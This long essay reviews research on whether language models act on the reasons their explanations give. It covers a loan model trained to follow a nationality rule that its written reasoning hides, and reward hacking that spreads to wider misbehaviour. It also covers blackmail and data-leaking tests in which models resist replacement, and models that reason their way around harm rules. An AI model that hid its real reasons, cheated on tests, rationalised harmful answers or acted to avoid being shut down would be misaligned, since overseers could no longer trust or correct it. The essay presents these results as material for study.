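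This is good evidence that the diagnosis was an operative reason for the answer, but it covers only one prompt, and the second network is an approximation that leaves part of the computation unexplained. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such evidence justifies trust only in similar cases. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably that circuitry controls what the model does). A model with deep understanding and a weak hold can make as many mistakes as one with shallow understanding, but the two problems need different remedies.

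The account may make it too easy to excuse failures. Whenever a model gets something wrong, its defenders can say that it had a good mechanism but a worse one determined the output. The conditions limit this defence, because a mechanism that didn't determine the output doesn't count as understanding in that case. Claiming that the good mechanism was present also requires evidence from inside the model, and for most failures nobody has looked for it.

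### Models too large to take apart

Most of this evidence comes from small models. One could object that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer, and may have enough capacity to memorise answers instead of learning general methods.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that larger size seems, if anything, to favour general methods. One reason is that small models tend to neglect rare kinds of problem, while larger models have the capacity to learn both rare and common ones. If so, a larger model should be more likely to learn to read the few reviews in which counting pleasant words gives the wrong label. Queloz and Beckmann also regard the small models as proof that networks of this type can form sound circuitry, though this doesn't show that any particular large model has done so.

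Queloz and Beckmann's main answer is that people can decide whether to trust a model on one kind of task without understanding the whole model. It may be enough to find the relevant information in its activations, check that the information is active in the cases that matter, and change it to see whether the answers change. Researchers have already done some of this with large models. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its behaviour. This still falls far short of tracing how such a model arrives at a diagnosis, or even a sentiment label. Where no such evidence exists, Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing behaviour instead, for example with new cases and changes of wording that should or should not alter the answer.

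They also expect AI companies to publish more evidence of this kind with each new model, as some have begun to do. People outside a company usually can't repeat the experiments on a model whose internal workings are not public, so they have to test its behaviour themselves or trust the company's account of what is inside.

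## Whether the explanation a model gives is the reason it used

Someone who can't look inside a model can still ask it why it gave a label. But the model has been trained on many human arguments and justifications, so it could probably give the right reason for calling the horror review positive even if the word "horror" had determined the label. A convincing explanation mainly shows that the model can produce what people accept as a good reason.

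An explanation can persuade without being right, so careful reading doesn't solve this problem. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave several models the same written reasoning about medical calculations, after removing any statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, but some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated explanations from four sources. Their ratings tracked how much the explanations increased agreement between models more closely than how often they led to the right answer, though four sources are too few to establish a pattern.

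### Testing an explanation by editing the text

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is the reason the model used. We usually can't check this directly, but we can test predictions that follow from the explanation. If a model's explanation for choosing "positive" is that the writer admits to being wrong, then changing "wrong" to "right" should change the label. We can also change something the explanation doesn't mention. If replacing "horror" with "romantic" changes the label, the explanation has left out part of the reason the model used.

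Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied this test to three kinds of explanation. The model could name the most important word, return the text with that word blanked out, or rewrite the text so that its own label would change. For "I hate waking up early", it might name "hate". The researchers then put the edited text to the model in a new conversation. The score is the share of $N$ texts whose label changes:

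$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's label, $x_i$ is the original text, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the text edited as the explanation suggests.

An accurate explanation can fail this test. Suppose a review calls a film dull, lazy and far too long. "Dull" may have contributed to the negative label, but the label will stay negative without it because the other complaints remain. Measuring the change in the label's probability would reveal the contribution. An explanation can also pass the test even though the model's reason is bad, for instance if the model correctly names "wrong" in the horror review but treats it as a pleasant word.

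### A loan model with a hidden rule

In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained a model to follow a rule that its explanations never revealed. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses of fictional loan applicants. For each applicant, the model wrote out its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for approving any Canadian and rejecting any American, regardless of the reasons it gave.

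After about 150 training steps, the model followed the rule for roughly 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applicants. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the written reasoning, and it found no case in which nationality served as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, but usually only in a summary of the applicant's details.

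One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. When the application said he was Canadian, the model wrote that the shortfall was no major concern and approved the loan. When it said he was American, the model treated the same shortfall as a sign of high risk and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, but the model's recommendations followed nationality almost without exception, whatever the applicant's finances. Changing an applicant's income would therefore hardly ever have changed the recommendation.

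The written reasoning still affected the outcome. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality and swapped the nationality in the application, but kept the reasoning. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, which is less surprising given that the reasoning often ended with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant was likely to repay on time. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new one, only about 37 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality seems to have shaped the reasoning, which then led to the recommendation. Written reasoning can therefore help produce an answer without revealing what the answer depends on.

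The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, including gender, age, education and income. The model learned all but one of them, and training only modestly changed how often it cited the relevant attribute, with increases for some rules and decreases for others. It cited income often, even before training. But it could call similar finances sound for one applicant and worrying for another, and GPT-4o-mini's check missed these inconsistencies.

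The researchers describe the work as incomplete and below publication standard. They point out that the rules were too simple to require any written reasoning. A model that has to work through several steps to reach an answer may be less able to leave them out.

### Sentiment in messages from Nairobi

In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues asked seven models to label and explain messages from WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The messages mix English, Swahili and a local slang called Sheng, and often express feelings indirectly. For example, "sawa tu" means "just okay" but can convey frustration. The researchers then tested the models on sentiment-reversed versions of 1,547 positive and negative messages.

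Their main score multiplies F1, a measure of correct labelling, by the share of messages for which the model returned a valid label. The last two columns separate these for the reversed messages:

| Model | Score, original | Score, reversed | Reversed messages labelled | F1 on those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
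| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

The GPT-4 versions kept their high scores and the smaller models fell, four of them by more than 0.4. Those four fell mostly because they returned no label for over half of the messages, and the labels they did return were usually right. Three of them labelled almost exactly the same share of messages, so I suspect a shared technical problem more than a failure to read the messages. Only Phi-4 clearly mislabelled many messages.

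GPT-4 also wrote the test. It produced three reversed versions of each message and chose the best one, so the reversed messages fit its own standard for positive and negative messages. When people checked a sample of 50, they found the sentiment clearly reversed in 79 percent and the wording natural in 68 percent. When GPT-4 judged the reversals, the figures were 98 and 97 percent. If that sample is typical, GPT-4 agreed with the intended label even for many messages that people found unclear, which suggests that its score is somewhat inflated. The advantage may not be unique to GPT-4, since Gemma and Mistral did equally well on the messages they labelled. Many reversals were also blunt, such as changing "Hahaha" to "This is not funny at all."

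Ochieng and colleagues report that the GPT-4 versions explained the reversed messages soundly, while smaller models often gave fluent but wrong explanations. Both GPT-4 versions scored 100 percent for faithfulness on these messages, compared with 70 percent for LLaMA, 69 for Mistral and 59 for OpenChat. The researchers describe sharp drops for these three after the reversal, but in their figures only OpenChat's score fell, from 78 percent on the original messages. Mistral's and LLaMA's scores rose slightly, from 62 and 68 percent, so their explanations were already poor before the reversal.

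In this study, an explanation was "faithful" if a rater found it true to the message and the label, with nothing invented. Nobody edited the messages to test whether the cited words had affected the label. Such ratings can reveal a careless explanation, but the loan model's explanations might well have passed because they fitted both the application and the recommendation.

### People misreport their reasons too

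People are often wrong about their own reasons too, so it may seem unfair to hold this against language models. In the classic study, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The passersby chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

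People also cited influences that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of the students said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, as they might for a stranger's. They describe an experiment in which people read about a job applicant, rated her, and reported how facts such as her looks and grades had affected their ratings. Observers who had only a brief description of each fact guessed its effects. Their guesses closely matched the reports, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. Both were accurate about ratings of her intelligence, where the influences were obvious, but not about how much people liked her. Nisbett and Wilson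 therefore proposed that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

They admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (a 2025 article) objects that the stockings experiment asked about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. Even so, people can be wrong about something as basic as what they chose. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, were secretly given the other one, and explained why they had preferred it.

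People explain their choices more accurately when they deliberately weigh several considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then say how much each attribute had mattered. They compared these reports with the actual weights, which they worked out from the choices. For the average person, the correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for guessing well.

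People can act on reasons even though they sometimes explain their behaviour wrongly, so a wrong explanation doesn't prove that a language model never acts on reasons. But this comparison gives us no grounds for trusting a model's explanations. A model trained on human text has probably learned the same theories about what causes what that the observers used, and could apply them to itself whether or not they fit. We also depend less on a model's reports than on a person's, because we can change one word of the input and run the model again as often as we like.

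### Training a model to explain its own labels

Doi and colleagues tried to make explanations more faithful by training on them. They used Tulu-2, an older chat model, in versions with 7 and 13 billion adjustable numbers. One of their three tasks was Sentiment140, a set of Twitter posts with positive and negative labels. To find out which word had influenced the model most, they blanked out each word $w$ in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's own label $\hat{y}$ fell:

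$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

They built 50,000 training explanations from the most influential words. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct labels without explanations. These are the shares of explanations on Sentiment140 that passed the editing test:

| Model and kind of explanation | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations |
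|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, names a word | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| 7B, blanks out a word | 10.2% | 9.9% | 27.1% |
| 7B, rewrites the text | 17.3% | 12.9% | 24.1% |
| 13B, names a word | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| 13B, blanks out a word | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| 13B, rewrites the text | 30.3% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

Training on explanations helped in every row, while training on labels did not. On the other two tasks, scores rose in nine of twelve comparisons. Most explanations still failed the test, but even a perfect choice of word would have scored only about a third. Blanking out the most influential word changed the label in only 34.2 percent of a sample of training texts for the 7B model, and 30.4 percent for the 13B model. With two labels, if any single word can change the label, the most influential one will. The trained 7B model came close to this limit.

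The training also improved some kinds of explanation it had not covered. Models that had learned to name a word on Sentiment140 became better at blanking out words and rewriting texts. The 13B model's scores for naming words on the other two tasks rose by 7.2 and 4.4 points. The other two kinds of explanation transferred poorly to new tasks.

These results don't show that the models had any special knowledge of themselves. Anyone could guess that "hate" matters in "I hate waking up early", and Doi and colleagues did not compare the models with an outside observer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that this omission can be serious. Models in earlier experiments had seemed to introspect because they learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted some of these labels equally well. *Me,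 Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though the ability varies between models and tasks.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did include an outside observer in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to predict how its answer would change if someone removed a particular part of the input. That part differed across three tasks: a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction placed before a Reddit post asking who was in the wrong, and a description of the user's role, which might affect whether the model refused a request.

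The training explanations described the original model and stayed fixed. But training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so the researchers added a penalty for giving different answers from the original:

$$\text{loss} = \text{explanation loss} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour}$$

The behaviour still changed somewhat. Suppose the original model answers A when a question contains the hint "A" and B when it doesn't. After training, it might answer B in both cases. An explanation that imitated the training examples would be that removing the hint changes the answer to B, whereas a faithful one would be that the answer stays the same.

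Some new examples called for different explanations depending on whether the model followed its old or new behaviour. On these, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour rather than its old 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for Reddit posts and 63 percent for refusals. The original model, which had no explanation training, explained itself correctly only 14 to 18 percent of the time, even with a few worked examples in the prompt.

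For the observer test, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained one. The copy was right on 78.5 percent of the hint questions, while the trained model was right about itself 88 percent of the time. The trained model's greater accuracy about itself meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, at least on this task.

The effect depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, behaviour changed much more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suspected that the effect requires training explanations that stay reasonably accurate as the model changes. They tested this by continually updating the explanations and making a set share of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70 percent were right, but not when 60 percent or fewer were. Varying the learning rate produced some evidence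 against this account, so it is probably incomplete.

The model may partly reuse the process that produces its answers when it explains them. When the researchers copied activations between questions, changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. Reuse would also account for another result. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without giving it explanations for them, and it still explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5 percent of the time.

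Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking, and they trained each model on only one kind of question. The question also names the possible influence, so the model never has to find it. A loan model trained this way might correctly answer that its recommendation would change if the applicant were American, but someone would first have to suspect that nationality mattered and ask about it.

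## What changes when models are trained on reasons as well as behaviour

Training a model to explain itself changes what it reports about its answers. Several groups have tried the more ambitious approach of training models on text that gives the reasons for a behaviour, hoping the models will then behave that way for those reasons. Most of this work is about what chatbots do when they have a chance to cause harm, and only one of the main experiments uses reviews. But the problem is the same as with the horror review, since a model can behave well in training, or give a correct label, for the wrong reason.

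### One set of examples, several reasons

Suppose a model learns from conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. It could learn that affordable things are better, that American things are better, or only that cream cheese is better than Brie. All three fit the examples, so to find out which of these the model has learned, we have to ask it about something other than cheese. *From personas to intentions* argues more generally that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives.

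Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this example to test whether developers can choose which reason a model learns. They wrote two model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave, with the same cheese preferences. One based the preferences on the value of affordable and accessible things, and the other on the value of American culture. They then produced varied documents about each spec.

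They trained one copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B on each of the two collections. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The two copies then made different choices in areas the conversations had never covered. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

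The documents openly discussed these values, so the models might have picked them up from the documents alone. To check this, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and some general chats, but not on any conversations about cheese. These copies showed the values less strongly, so the cheese conversations had strengthened values that they never mentioned.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let $D$ be the cheese examples. By Bayes' rule,

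$$\frac{P(\text{affordability} \mid D)}{P(\text{America} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{affordability})}{P(D \mid \text{America})} \times \frac{P(\text{affordability})}{P(\text{America})}$$

Both values predict the examples equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. But the examples make it less likely that the model has neither value and chooses at random. Suppose the documents give affordability a probability of 4 percent, pro-American values 1 percent, and random choice 95 percent. Random choice would match six cheese examples only once in 64 tries. After six examples, affordability has a probability of about 62 percent, pro-American values 15 percent, and random choice 23 percent. This shows how the documents could determine which value the examples strengthen, although training a network is not literally a calculation of this kind,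 and I have left out the possibility that the model simply prefers certain cheeses.

The experiment doesn't show that the first copy chose cream cheese because it was cheap. The documents may have taught it that liking cream cheese and liking cheap things belong to the same character. Training on one preference would then strengthen the other, even if neither was the reason for the other.

### From cheese to blackmail

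Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email, comes across evidence that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. They wrote a spec that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why it is risky to think that the end justifies the means. The spec also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

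After training on documents about this spec, the models learned from simple conversations in which an assistant followed it. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning. These are the shares of tests in which the models behaved harmfully:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
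| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combination. But the copies in the middle row had also learned from reasoning about the spec, so the table compares two ways of teaching reasons rather than teaching reasons with training on behaviour alone.

The advantage of the documents also depends on how much other training a model gets. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result as without them, not counting the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. When trained on up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful behaviour with or without the documents, though a harder test might still show a difference.

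A developer could also write more rules instead of explaining the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added detailed subrules, and another added explanations of the values behind the rules. The two longer specs had the same length, and the training data had the same number of tokens for all three. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule so that it justified a harmful action:

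| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked best, clearly so for Qwen2.5, and the amount of text can't explain their lead over subrules. But this measure is based on the reasoning the models wrote, so a model trained on explanations of its rules may only have learned to write about them more faithfully.

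In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader worried that a model that already knows what it is might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and pretend to fit it. One of the researchers replied that the Llama models had read the documents before they learned to act as an assistant. But the models in the experiments on harmful behaviour had already been through chat training.

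### Anthropic's lessons from its own models

Anthropic had a practical reason to study this, because Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. To stop it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) generated situations much like the tests, in which an assistant has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

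They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The best version of this instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript they kept, but was now more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of passing over the unethical option. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The reasoning was part of the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's private thinking.

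The assistant refused in both sets, so learning to refuse can't explain the difference. The amount of text probably can't either, since the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results. But the extra instruction also encouraged openness and deference to people, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result by training on conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. For example, the user might ask for help with a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of such advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test, with a misalignment rate of around 1 percent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude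 Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. We would expect these results if the advice taught something more general than how to pass the test.

Revision mattered far more than the other steps in producing the advice. After writing a first draft, Claude reread the whole conversation with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of Claude's values and character) and rewrote the response to fit that part better. The misalignment rate was 19 percent without this step and 2 percent without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, though the 2 percent could be due to chance.

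The first drafts already gave advice about ethical problems, and an instruction had encouraged Claude to follow the constitution when writing them. So putting some reasons in the text is apparently not enough. The rewritten responses may have given better reasons, but rewriting can also improve the advice, the tone and the clarity, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

### Naming the shortcut during training

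Researchers can point out the wrong reason instead of explaining the right one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with restaurant reviews in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. They chose the training reviews so that all those mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of its topics, which made the shortcut of relying on ambiance easier to learn. In the test reviews, the link between ambiance and ratings was reversed.

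Ordinary training taught the model the shortcut and lowered its accuracy on the test. For the inoculated models, the researchers added an instruction to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," and left it out of the test. The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even the worst instruction did much better than ordinary training followed by a warning at test time.

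Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also helped in another version, where food was the misleading topic and the prompts didn't list the topics.

It may seem odd that telling a model to use a shortcut keeps it from adopting the shortcut. A likely explanation is that the instruction does the work that a habit would otherwise have to do. Suppose that the model gives a review that mentions ambiance a high rating with probability

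$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}$$

Here $a$ is a habit of rating such reviews highly, which is always active, and $b$ is the effect of the instruction, which is zero when there is no instruction. If the correct rating is high, training strengthens the habit in proportion to $1-p$. Before the habit forms, $a = 0$, so without an instruction $p$ and $1-p$ are both 0.5. If the instruction makes $b$ equal to 2.2, then $p$ is 0.9 and $1-p$ is 0.1, so training strengthens the habit a fifth as much. The model still has to distinguish a 3 from a 4, and because the mention of ambiance can't tell it which is correct, it has to use something else in the review.

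If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better when the model already follows it before training. Wichers and colleagues found this, with a correlation of 0.90 in the restaurant experiment. The model should also keep the shortcut and tie it to the instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without it.

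Inoculation, like training on edited reviews, requires someone to know about the shortcut first. The wording of the instruction can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation also discourages one wrong reason without teaching the model the right one.

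### Whether rewarding an act strengthens its motive

Fiora Starlight, who writes about language models, explains results like these by what she calls motive reinforcement. On this view, rewarding a model for an act strengthens both the act and the motive that led to it. Two models that do the same thing for different reasons could therefore receive the same reward and turn out differently.

The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, where a model learns how different kinds of people write. If later training rewards a certain kind of text, it strengthens whatever in the model makes that text more likely, which may include a representation of the sort of person who would write it. In one experiment that Starlight cites, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give outdated 19th-century names when asked to name a kind of bird. The model then expressed 19th-century views about men and women. The bird-name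 training hadn't mentioned these views, but people who used those names would often have held them.

Starlight's other main evidence comes from reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by tricking the tests that check a program. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to do this began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling the models not to cheat made this wider misbehaviour nearly 50 percent worse, while the two instructions that most strongly encouraged cheating reduced the wider misbehaviour by around 70 percent or more. On Starlight's reading, cheating strengthens a dishonest character when it goes against instructions, but not when the model has been invited to cheat and is therefore cooperating.

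Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models that learned to cheat under an instruction calling it acceptable scored about as well on tests of misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny also note that another team found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

A simpler account can explain part of this. If an instruction already produces some of the behaviour, training strengthens the habit less, as in the restaurant experiment. An instruction not to cheat should then have the opposite effect, because $b$ becomes negative in the formula and the push on the habit grows. This explanation doesn't require motives, which seem out of place in a task about ambiance. But it doesn't explain why a habit of cheating on programming tests should spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. For that to happen, training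 must strengthen something with broad effects, as it did with the bird names. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether this is a motive or just a set of associated habits.

There is also a technical objection to one version of the thesis. Starlight argues that Claude 3 Opus may have become better behaved partly because it kept describing its own good motives, and training rewarded the answers that contained these descriptions. But reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of an answer only if its reward $r$ is above the average $\bar{r}$, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose that a model describes its good motives in all ten attempts at a task, and that six attempts earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0. The average is 0.6, so the total push on the habit of describing motives is

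$$6 \times (1-0.6) + 4 \times (0-0.6) = 0$$

Training favours a model's habit of talking about its good motives only if the habit is correlated with success. Starlight argues that it is, because models that do this tend to act on those motives, but this claim needs evidence.

Starlight also restricts the claim to descriptions that seem sincere. She thinks rewarding a model for calling a request for help with cheating on a test "a moment of extreme moral gravity" would only teach it to be phony. But with this restriction, any failure could be blamed on insincerity. To avoid this, she suggests looking inside a pretrained model as it reads the training text to find out what it infers about the writer, then using that to predict the effects of training. These predictions could be tested and proved wrong, but she had not had the resources to try this.

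Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a more worrying result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against causing harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. The models learned to give such answers, and in 92 percent of cases they argued in their reasoning that the rule didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 percent for a model that had received the same rewards without learning the constitution. After the reinforcement learning, the models still reasoned about their rules, but they now did so to excuse breaking them.

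### Better text, more text or better reasons

All these studies compare different training texts, and texts that explain reasons also tend to differ in other ways. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), training on documents that associated AI with compassion raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of concern for animals to 77 percent, compared with 40 percent after training on questions and answers with similar content. But the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens, while the one trained on questions and answers learned from only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The documents' advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

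Training text may help just by drawing attention to a subject. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both sets explained why the AI had chosen as it did. After further training in reasoning, the first copy did better on questions that closely resembled the documents. But in most tests of conversation, the two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. The three did not differ significantly when acting as agents.

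OpenAI suggests that both collections may have helped the models learn from later training by making misbehaviour more salient. If so, it made little difference which behaviour the documents showed or what reasons they gave for it. But the documents were stories about fictional AIs, not explanations of how the model itself should behave, so the result is stronger evidence against using this kind of document than against explaining rules in general.

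Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons more directly. Their three constitutions had the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For instance, the third said that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. When the researchers asked for the reason behind a choice, the model trained on the second constitution cited that constitution, and the model trained on the third cited benefits to America. But after being rewarded for harmful answers, all three models were about equally harmful and made the same kinds of excuse.

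This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. But the experiments differ. Li and colleagues did not later reward models for breaking the rules, and they explained each rule at length. Loyalty to a country is a rather poor reason to be honest, so a model might well learn to recite it without relying on it. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, and they warn that their findings may depend on the constitutions they wrote.

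The most useful comparison would hold the quality and quantity of the text constant and change only the reasons. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) comes close to this. The study used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution and the same number based on a handbook about careful work. Both collections were drafted in the same steps, and each contained 45 million tokens. If the first collection improves a model's ethics more than the second, good writing alone can't explain the difference. The constitution's content might still explain it even without the reasons, so the comparison also needs a collection that describes the same good behaviour but gives no reasons or bad ones.

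Models also pick up patterns that nobody meant to teach. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but together, the examples taught it to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" The examples had reasons behind them, but the model learned to ask without learning when asking was reasonable, which is the kind of shortcut that classifiers learn.

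### Acting for a reason or writing about it

Google DeepMind found that its early models could recall the traits they had read about before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a related gap in their models, which, after training on the constitution, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Yet models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they did not seem to have merely memorised it.

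Asking a model about its values is therefore a weak test, and even a long series of questions can mislead. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model defended this view in debates, applied it to related questions and approved of its own cheating. If it had really come to see cheating as helpful, learning to cheat should not have made it worse in other ways, but it did. On a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, the runs trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them.

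The same method worked for a link that the model had not already learned. A model was trained on documents saying that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. When it then learned to cheat, it judged actions that way more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than break old ones. The link between cream cheese and affordability was also new, so the cheese experiment may make teaching a reason look easier than it usually is.

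Their approach tests a reason by what happens when the model learns something else. A more direct test is to change the facts that make the reason apply, as with edits to a review. For the cheese models, it could look like this:

| Choice | Cares about price | Cares about America | Has learned only the cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese or Brie, at the usual prices | cream cheese | cream cheese | cream cheese |
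| Cream cheese or Brie, with Brie on sale for less | Brie | cream cheese | cream cheese |
| A cheap Japanese pen or an expensive American one | Japanese pen | American pen | no preference |

Li and colleagues' questions about art and transport resemble the last row. The middle row tests whether the model chooses a cheese because of its price. A model with separate habits of choosing cream cheese and choosing cheap things in general might pass the last row and fail the middle one. If the model chooses the Brie, researchers could suppress its representation of price and check whether it returns to cream cheese.

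One could run a similar experiment on sentiment, using only those reviews from the horror fans' website in which the word "horror" and the writer's praise point to the same label. Before fine-tuning, one copy of a model would train on documents that explain why a label should depend on what the writer thought of the film. A second copy would train on equally good documents arguing that horror films deserve positive labels, and a third on documents about careful work. All three would then train on the same reviews and label the sentence "I expected to love this horror film, and I was wrong." The first copy should answer "negative" and the second "positive". If the first and third copies gave the same answers to several hundred such sentences, explaining what makes a label right would have had no more effect on the answers than the documents about careful work.
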